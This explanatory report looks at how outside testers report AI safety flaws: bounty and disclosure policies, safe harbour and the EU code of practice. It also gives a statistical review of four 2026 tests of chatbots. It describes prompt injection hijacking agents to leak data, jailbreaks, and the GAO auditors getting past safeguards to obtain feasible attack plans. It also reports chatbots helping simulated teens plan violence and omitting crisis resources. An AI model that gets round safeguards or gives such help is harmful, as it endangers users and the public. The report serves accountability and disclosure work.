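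Some reports can already reach developers through the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the centre's reporting platform. Staff review each report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This is close to the coordination centre in the 2025 proposal, but the staff are security specialists, and the university's examples of follow-up, such as numbered vulnerability notices, come from software security. It is unclear whether they would act on a report that a chatbot gave bad advice about medicines.

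A change at CISA has since complicated this route. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report after 17 November 2026 must use a separate platform, VINCE-NT. The older platform, VINCE, still accepts reports for the centre itself. Neither the form nor the university's announcement mentions a link between FLARE-AI and VINCE-NT, so a tester who wants CISA's help should contact the agency directly.

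Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers advised on the form, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to read and answer every report sent through it. Several unspecified organisations committed to connecting their systems.

In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) quotes Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, who welcomes the project because existing reporting systems are fragmented. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, also sees uses for it but warns that such schemes can attract large numbers of minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations.

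A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 could provide that backing. It would require NIST to write standards for reporting AI flaws and to run a central database of those flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI team advised on the bill and have an interest in its success.

### Which safety flaws developers accept

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Many involve agents, AI products that carry out tasks for a user. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants text that takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak private information. The programme also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's secrets, and ways to evade account bans.

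A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. This rule filters out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, which could be expected to succeed against 100 people if tried on 1,000. The announcement gives no minimum number of tries. Six successes in ten tries would meet the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 31% to 83%.

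OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If Orin were an OpenAI product, the reporter could easily argue that a double dose of medicine harms users. The reporter would find it much harder to show that a discrete fix exists without seeing the system prompt, the filters or the model's training.

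Some jailbreaks qualify for a private bounty programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary bounty for biological risks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Testers must apply, and they earn the full reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the company's whole set of biosafety challenges.

The public bounty terms that Anthropic published in May 2026 cover only its infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Testers can report these problems to Anthropic by email, with enough detail to reproduce them. The company promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days but doesn't say whether that deadline applies to emailed reports.

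Anthropic also has an invite-only programme for testing its safety systems. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company said it would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats.

Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty program for AI products lists four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three. Reports about harmful content go through other channels. Their survey also cites a study of AI companies' disclosure policies by Piao, Li and Woods, which found that many companies had no clearly defined reporting channel.

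These programmes mostly reward testers for finding what an attacker could do. That makes sense for biological weapons, where one determined person could cause enormous harm. But many outside tests look for harm to users who ask ordinary questions, and developers offer those testers much less.

### When testers may publish

OpenAI (2025) asks testers who find security vulnerabilities not to share the details while it works on a fix, and then to agree on a date for disclosure. Its policy sets no deadline for the fix. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it aimed to authorise disclosure within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

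Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have written confirmation from the company. It doesn't say how long that may take. A tester who follows this rule therefore can't publish once a deadline passes, which people who find software flaws can usually do. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies, which helps when several products share a flaw.

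Testers in OpenAI's biological programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme's announcement doesn't say how long the agreement lasts or whether testers may publish a general account of a failure. An organisation that wants to warn the public should settle both points before it applies.

Journalists can avoid these restrictions by staying out of the bounty programmes and giving up any reward. But the product's terms of service still apply to them, and they may lose the legal protection that comes with following a programme's rules.

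Even after a developer fixes a flaw, the public may never hear of it. OpenAI assigns entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, mainly for software it distributes. It generally doesn't assign them for problems on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. If OpenAI corrected a fault in ChatGPT's medical advice, the catalogue would therefore have no entry for it, and the tester's report might be the only public record.

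### Protection from lawsuits and account bans

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under its bounty policy, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith. The promise applies to testing for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the company, so it doesn't clearly protect a journalist testing a model's medical advice for a news story. The promise also doesn't mention account bans, which a safe harbour of the kind proposed in 2024 would cover.

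Under the bounty rules, participants must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to their requests, which helps Anthropic distinguish researchers from criminals. But a reporter who wants to know what an ordinary parent would see can't use an account that identifies them as a tester.

HackerOne, which hosts the programme, has tried to close the gap for safety research. In January, it announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to people who test their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the promise is meant to extend to AI safety and unintended behaviour. It builds partly on the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main US computer-crime law.

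Standard safe harbour text protects testers only if a developer adopts it. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy leaves the fields for the AI safe harbour and the older safe harbour for security research blank. The record for the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed that month marks the programme as covered by the older safe harbour. Safety testers can't rely on blank fields, but the blanks don't prove that testers lost protection, since the new policy contains Anthropic's own promise.

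OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty announcement doesn't mention legal protection, so it doesn't clarify the ambiguous scope of the company's 2024 safe harbour. A campaign group that wants to test ChatGPT should read the programme's full rules and ask OpenAI in writing about anything they leave unclear.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains stronger promises than these programmes, but for fewer testers. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to models already on the market. Each developer publishes its selection criteria and chooses evaluators from those who apply. Access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which outside testers of commercial products don't normally see.

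Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. An account ban would presumably count as technical retaliation. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) only in exceptional cases.

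Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The chapter concerns the most advanced models and systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A reporter who opens a free account to ask about children's medicines isn't a selected evaluator and isn't testing for one of these risks. The reporter could cite the code as evidence that a major developer can accept a six-week limit, but probably couldn't claim the code's protection.

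### How much of the proposals developers have taken up

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation in early 2025, and developers' policies often discouraged it. The table compares the main proposals of 2024 and 2025 with the terms and systems in place by late 2026.

| Proposal | Taken up? | Main gap |
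|---|---|---|
| A way to report safety flaws | Partly | Often an email address or feedback form with few promises |
| Bounties for safety flaws | Partly | Ordinary harmful answers mostly excluded |
| Legal safe harbour for safety tests | Partly | Unclear for journalists and campaign groups |
| Protection from account bans | Partly | Promised in the EU code to selected evaluators |
| A fixed limit on delays to publication | Partly | Same limit as above; no deadline in the OpenAI and Anthropic security policies |
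| A standard report form | Partly | FLARE-AI works, but delivers to few recipients |
| A coordination centre for AI flaws | Partly | CERT reviews some reports, with a focus on security |
| An independent panel for disputes | No | OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves |

Bounties have changed the most. OpenAI excluded model safety from its first programme, launched in 2023, on the grounds that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs", as TechTarget reported. Three years later it pays for reports of some of these problems, but it has kept part of its objection by requiring discrete remediation steps. Google makes a similar argument against disclosure programmes for attacks on safeguards.

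The objection is mainly an argument against paying for each bug, because a developer can't easily set a price for a tendency that appears in 2% of answers. A developer that pays nothing could still acknowledge a report about bad medical advice within three days, tell the tester what it changed and promise not to close the tester's account.

Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts or answers, could swamp a reporting system. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI, and it requires a working demonstration of each vulnerability. A tester who sends exact prompts, full transcripts and the number of attempts therefore helps the developer and has a better chance of getting an answer.

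Developers have sometimes acted on outside findings. In mid-2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a way to trick AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas, into ignoring their safeguards. LayerX told Knight that the companies responsible had fixed the problem. The flaw let an attacker use a browser to attack a website, a kind of problem security teams already know how to handle. Outsiders cannot calculate how many reported flaws in chatbot answers get fixed, because developers publish too little about the reports they receive.

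## How far recent outside tests report these details

People argue about outside tests mostly in the press, and four tests from 2026 show how much of such an argument a reader can settle. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran the first with CNN. The others came from Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology; the US Government Accountability Office (GAO); and Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products for AI systems. All four drew press coverage, so they may not be typical, and four is too few to support general conclusions.

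### Ten chatbots and an older Gemini model

CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published their findings on 11 March 2026. They created two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Their 18 scenarios covered several kinds of violent attack. In each conversation, the first two prompts hinted at the user's intentions and the last two asked for practical help. The researchers tried each combination twice, for 720 responses in total, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. That is 72 per chatbot, which fits 18 scenarios with two requests for help each, tried twice.

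Engadget reported that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT helped in more than half of cases. The two products may use different models, system prompts or filters, and readers would need those details to explain the difference in results.

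With 72 responses from each chatbot, the test can distinguish one that nearly always helped from one that usually refused. It can't rank chatbots with similar results, such as Perplexity and Meta AI, which differ by only two responses. Claude refused to give actionable help in 49 of its 72 responses, or 68%. If all 72 were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 57% to 78%. But they come from only 18 scenarios, and cautiously counting each scenario as one observation widens the interval to 45% to 85%. The result is therefore good evidence about these scenarios but much weaker evidence about similar ones.

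The grading categories also need an explanation. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of responses, or about 55, but refused in 49. So at least six responses discouraged the user without counting as refusals. Some of these may have combined a warning with useful information, and others may have been vague. A reader who counted them differently from CCDH could get a noticeably different refusal rate.

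Google objected to the test. Its spokesperson said that the researchers had tested "an older model that no longer powers Gemini", according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. The spokesperson also said that Google had reviewed the current model internally, and that it had responded appropriately to the "vast majority" of prompts and provided no actionable information beyond what people can find in a library or on the open web.

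The first objection is probably true and doesn't contradict CCDH. The tests ended at least ten weeks before publication, long enough for a developer to replace a model. CCDH's result describes what Gemini's users could get in late 2025, while Google's reply is about March 2026. A news story that says Gemini "helps" plan attacks, in the present tense, goes beyond what the test found. The researchers could have repeated a few Gemini conversations in the week before publication and reported both results.

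Google's other objection is to the grading rule. CCDH counted practical help as a failure, while Google apparently discounts help that is easy to find elsewhere. A map or a shop's address might therefore be harmless under Google's rule, but CCDH's rule counts giving either to someone who has just hinted at violence as a failure. More samples would not settle this disagreement, but the transcripts would let readers apply both rules. Google's "vast majority" is harder to assess than CCDH's figure because it could mean 80% or 99%, and the published statement doesn't give the number of prompts.

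CNN gave its full findings to all ten companies, according to Mashable. This is much better than only asking them for comment, and it may be why Google could run its own review. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers in its product. By October 2025, it had also announced that it would stop letting minors have open-ended conversations, so readers need to know the test account's age and whether the new restriction applied. If it did, Character.AI failed to enforce the restriction, in addition to the failure in the chatbot's answers.

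### ChatGPT for Teens and the missing parental alerts

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had an unusual advantage because it had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts for five weeks when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and features that OpenAI turns on for users aged 13 to 17. The institute ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts across both periods.

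The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children and urges OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. Its findings are more mixed. ChatGPT consistently refused sexual role-play and generally didn't provide methods of self-harm, and the clinicians who reviewed its answers often judged them sound. But it named no professional or medical resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one, and parents seldom received the alerts that OpenAI had advertised.

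For the main test of those alerts, the institute opened more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then posed as teenagers in crisis for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, but parent accounts received four in the institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

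OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and its spokesperson told NPR that the researchers hadn't waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but it kept its conclusion.

Both explanations fit most of the evidence. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had presumably also been linked for weeks. The new accounts had neither a long history of such conversations nor weeks of being linked. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can help distinguish between the two explanations, and the institute doesn't report how many there were.

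Even a few accounts that had been linked for long enough would be informative. If there were six and none produced an alert, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert would be 39%, which is low for a feature meant for emergencies. If there were only two, the bound would be 78%, and OpenAI's objection would be much stronger. The institute could settle most of the dispute by publishing the time of each link and each conversation. It could also open a dozen new accounts, wait a day and run the test again.

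The institute does not date each conversation, which also matters because OpenAI switched on its alerts about eating disorders only on 10 September, halfway through the second test period. Two of the four invented teenagers in the alert test had eating disorders, and no conversation they had before that date could have produced the new alert. A screenshot from 17 September comes from a free account for a 16-year-old, which matches one of these two characters and suggests that at least some of the conversations took place late enough.

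OpenAI's objection is also less damaging than it seems, because the company added the three-hour wait to its help page only after it had seen the institute's draft. Parents who linked an account before then had no reason to expect a delay. The test therefore shows that a family could have set up the feature, had a crisis the same afternoon and received no warning.

The institute reports how long it tested, which makes the dispute over age estimates easier to follow. Testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days, with many hints that the user was in middle school, and eventually stated that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into teen mode. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its system can take up to two weeks and adds some protections in the meantime. The test therefore shows that seven days and an explicit statement of age were not enough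 to trigger teen mode on those accounts, but it leaves open whether two weeks would have been.

OpenAI and Common Sense agree that teenagers can easily leave the tutoring mode during hours that a parent has set aside for study. OpenAI told Fried that it designed the feature this way after consulting experts and teenagers. Common Sense considers the feature a failed parental control, and more data wouldn't change either view.

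The overall rating would probably be the same even if OpenAI were right about the alerts. The institute requires a product to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures and point the user to help, and ChatGPT missed that threshold before and after the launch. A failure on one of the severe harms is enough for the worst child safety score. A parent who reads only "unacceptable risk" might wrongly assume that every disputed finding contributed to it.

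### The fall in hotline mentions

In the institute's most quoted comparison, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of relevant responses before the launch and 23% afterwards. Fowler, who works for the institute, reports these figures in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) but doesn't give the number of responses behind them. A reader might assume that the percentages come from the 4,000 prompts in the headline, split about evenly between the two periods.

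They come from a much smaller set. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute ran those prompts on accounts for 13-year-olds in both periods.

To see whether 201 is enough, let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and n the number of responses in each period. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the change is

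(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

The interval excludes zero when the part after the ± sign is smaller than the difference. Solving for n gives

n > 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

With rates of 0.33 and 0.23, the sum in square brackets is 0.2211 + 0.1771, or 0.3982. The test requires 3.84 × 0.3982/0.01 responses in each period, or about 153. The institute had 201, so the fall passes the test. With 201 responses per period, the interval for the fall runs from 1.3 to 18.7 percentage points. ChatGPT very likely named hotlines less often on this kind of prompt, but the true fall could be trivial or almost twice the published one.

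The same calculation gives a more balanced picture when applied to the institute's other measures.

| The response mentions | Before launch | After launch | Change in points | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 | −19 to −1 |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% | −10 | −19 to −1 |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 | −19 to +1 |
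| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 | −11 to +5 |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | +1 to +13 |

The share of responses with at least one professional or medical resource fell slightly after the launch, but the fall could easily be chance. ChatGPT offered no such resource in about one in four of these cases, compared with nearly as many before. It also referred more teenagers to a trusted adult after the launch. The hotline figure is accurate, but on its own it makes the change look worse than the full results do.

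The responses aren't really independent, because the institute used the same 201 prompts in both periods. McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed, would be more suitable. The percentages imply that about 66 responses mentioned a hotline before the launch and 46 after it. With those totals, the fall would be significant under McNemar's test if ten or more prompts drew a hotline mention both times. That seems likely, because 88% of responses to prompts about suicide and self-harm mentioned one before the launch and 77% did after.

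The institute has 201 responses, 1.31 times the 153 that the calculation requires. If clustering among similar prompts inflates the variance by more than that factor, the simple interval will include zero.

The results by topic suggest strong clustering. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. A figure of 3% requires at least 29 responses, so if the topic figures come from the same 201 prompts, ChatGPT named a hotline on at least 18 fewer depression prompts, nearly the whole net fall of about 20. A test with more questions about drugs and fewer about depression could have found an increase. For OpenAI's engineers, the fall on depression is far more useful to know about than the overall ten-point fall.

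These results don't show that teen mode caused the change. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. OpenAI also pointed its API alias for ChatGPT's latest model to a new snapshot on 6 August, in the middle of the first period, so the "before" figures may combine results from two models.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. This could be true even if Common Sense is right, because total displays can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or more of them mention drugs. To compare the two claims, readers would need OpenAI's rate per relevant conversation and its rule for deciding which conversations are relevant.

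The institute describes its grading unusually well for a test of this kind, but the grading's reliability is unknown. Testers recorded whether each response named a hotline, which leaves little room for error. It is harder to judge whether a response pointed to a "specific" professional, and the institute states that it didn't calculate how often its graders agreed. This omission matters most for the fall from 68% to 58%, because the interval for that change only just excludes zero.

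### Four platforms that the auditors did not match to results

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 that were meant to show that a failure can happen. After consulting experts, the auditors chose two scenarios, one involving explosives and the other the electrical grid. They selected the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to one scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

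All four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing or suspending accounts, but the auditors got past them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including one who led a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

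GAO's auditors ran the experiment once on each platform. The results support the claim that these products can help a determined person plan an attack, and the expert review makes that evidence stronger than the chatbots' answers alone. But with one success in one attempt, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 21% to 100%, and it applies only to people with skill and persistence similar to the auditors'. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

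The test can't rank the four platforms either. Each faced only one scenario, so a difference between two platforms could come from the platform, the scenario or luck. GAO labels the results A to D and doesn't reveal which platform each letter represents. This prevents journalists from building a ranking that the design couldn't support and avoids directing criminals to a particular platform.

GAO also withheld information about the models, though the case for keeping this secret is weaker. Every platform failed, so listing the four model versions would not reveal which one produced which plan. Without that list, a reader in November can't tell whether the companies have replaced the models tested in April.

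The four companies did not contest the results in the replies ABC News describes. They told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. It isn't clear whether they received full transcripts, which they would need to confirm that their changes block the same approach. GAO could test whether the changes work by repeating each attempt on the current products and publishing only whether it succeeded.

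GAO also argues that the platforms assembled the information within hours rather than weeks or months, though it acknowledges that the information wasn't new. The tests measured the time with AI, so the comparison needs separate evidence. The strongest evidence would come from a group of similar people trying the same work with an ordinary search engine.

### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

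*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It compares how often each model complied with a single harmful prompt with how often it complied over a longer conversation. Conley and Chang argue that the usual single-prompt score is a poor basis for security decisions because the two tests rank the models differently.

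Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was more than 55 percentage points higher in conversations, and over half of the models had a gap of at least 15 points in either direction, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Failure rates in conversations ranged from about 8%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, to 88%.

Part of such a gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. A developer could fairly ask for the number of turns and the failure rate per turn before accepting that its model "collapses" under pressure.

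Extra chances can't explain all the differences in results, however. All three Amazon Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, although more tries alone should have raised their failure rates. The two tests must differ in some other way, such as the prompts, the style of the attacks or the grading. Readers would need those details to know whether a gap reflects the model or the test.

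The Nova results also don't fit the report's subtitle, *How Frontier Closed Models Collapse Under Iterative Pressure*. Some models became much less safe in longer conversations, but three became safer. The opening summary's more careful claim, that single-prompt scores "may be an insufficient basis" for decisions, has much better support because it doesn't require every model to get worse.

Later coverage distorted the numbers further. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts the 88% figure directly after a claim about biological weapons. The low end of the quoted range, 8%, matches Nova 2 Lite's overall rate in the May report, so the headline seems to apply a range for many kinds of harmful request to bioweapon queries alone. A table of results by subject next to the overall range would make this mistake less likely.

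Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion. If buyers believe that models can't resist attacks in long conversations, more of them will pay for a separate layer of protection. Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security that buyers should ask how a model holds up against attackers who adapt. The advice is sensible, but it also works as marketing. The finding that single-prompt tests miss many failures is plausible, but readers have reason to want the raw results, or a repeat of the tests by someone with no commercial interest in the outcome.

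The Next Web's article doesn't include a response from any developer to Cisco's figures. A dispute over them would probably be about the number of turns, the grader and the exact model versions, because these details could move a model from one end of the ranking to the other.

### The four tests against the minimum list

The table applies one rule to all four tests. "Reported" means the published details answer the item's main questions for the tester's central result. "Partly reported" means they answer some but leave at least one open. "Not found" means they answer none. "Not applicable" means the product hides the information from the people who use it. If a tester says it didn't do something, that counts as an answer, so the marks measure openness, not quality.

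Only the Common Sense column draws on a detailed account by the tester. The CCDH, GAO and Cisco columns draw on summaries and news coverage, which is also what most readers see. Items marked "not found" in those three columns may appear in the full reports.

| Item | CCDH and CNN | Common Sense Media | GAO | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Version and dates | Partly reported: months of testing, no model versions | Partly reported: exact test periods, no model version | Partly reported: season, model details withheld | Partly reported: model names, no test dates |
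| Access surface and system prompt | Partly reported: ages and countries of accounts | Reported: plans, ages, links and main settings | Not found | Not found |
| Sampling settings | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not found | Not found |
| Numbers of prompts and samples | Reported | Reported | Partly reported: one run per platform, number of prompts unknown | Not found |
| Grader and its validation | Not found | Reported: testers and clinicians, agreement not calculated | Partly reported: expert checks, no measure of agreement | Not found |
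| Disclosure to the developer | Partly reported: full findings, no date | Partly reported: draft shared and corrected, no date | Partly reported: findings on request, contents unclear | Not found |
| Funding and ties | Not found | Partly reported: money from AI companies, names missing | Reported: public auditor, study requested by a named senator | Partly reported: authors' employer, no statement of commercial interest |

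A stricter scorer could reasonably lower two of Common Sense's marks. Its access surface counts as reported because the institute lists everything a user could set, although it can't see ChatGPT's system prompt. Its numbers count as reported even though its best-known percentages often appear without the 201.

Some reports omit model versions for different reasons. GAO withheld them, while app testers often can't confirm which model answered. Common Sense dated individual screenshots, which is the next best option because OpenAI can look up those conversations and readers can compare the dates with OpenAI's release notes.

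The funding row shows why naming funders matters. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses money from "the makers of some of the technologies we evaluate" and states that the institute controls its own results, but it doesn't name those makers in that statement. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the funders. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also reports that Common Sense receives money from OpenAI.

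The institute has thus received money from both the company it criticised and one of that company's main competitors. It had earlier rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk". Nothing suggests that the money affected either rating, and funding from both sides may be less worrying than funding from one. But a reader who learned of the funding later from a rival's press office might suspect that it did affect the ratings. One sentence disclosing the funding in the assessment would prevent that.

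### Testing policies at newsrooms, campaign groups and security firms

In the sources on the four cases, Common Sense is the only tester with a published policy specifically for testing AI products. In *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the Youth AI Safety Institute commits to asking a company for information before testing begins. It finishes the assessment whether or not the company answers. It then shares its findings before publication, considers factual corrections and notes any changes the company has made in the meantime.

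In the ChatGPT assessment, the institute learned about the three-hour delay because it shared its draft, and it could then tell readers about it. But the policy doesn't require a new test when a developer finds a possible fault in the method. Such a requirement would be useful here, because a test with a dozen new accounts could largely settle the dispute.

According to the policy, researchers "often" repeat a prompt because a model's answers vary, but the policy sets no minimum number of repeats. It also doesn't require researchers to give the number of responses behind each percentage, name the model version or measure agreement between graders. It does set a firm threshold of 95% for clear crisis disclosures, and it states that clinical guidance and experts inform such thresholds.

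The institute's risk scale makes some of those details less important to the final rating. Its top category covers any severe harm that is more than "unlikely", so a product whose severe failures are "infrequent" gets the same label as one whose severe failures are "expected". That may be the right rule for a child in danger, but parents can't tell from the rating whether a product has improved, which the before-and-after test was meant to measure.

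The policy cites none of the seven published checklists, but the Youth AI Safety Institute announced in *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* that it plans to develop "transparent standards for what to measure" and validated methods with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. If those standards cover reporting as well as testing, they could reach the campaign groups that the existing checklists mostly leave out.

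No comparable policy has turned up for CNN, CCDH or Cisco, and none of the four testers appears to have cited a published checklist. GAO has general standards for government audits, known as the Yellow Book, but they aren't specific to AI. Other newsrooms and security firms may have their own rules, including private ones. A newspaper that already requires two sources for a serious allegation could also require stories about chatbot tests to give the number of responses behind any percentage and the test dates for any product they name.
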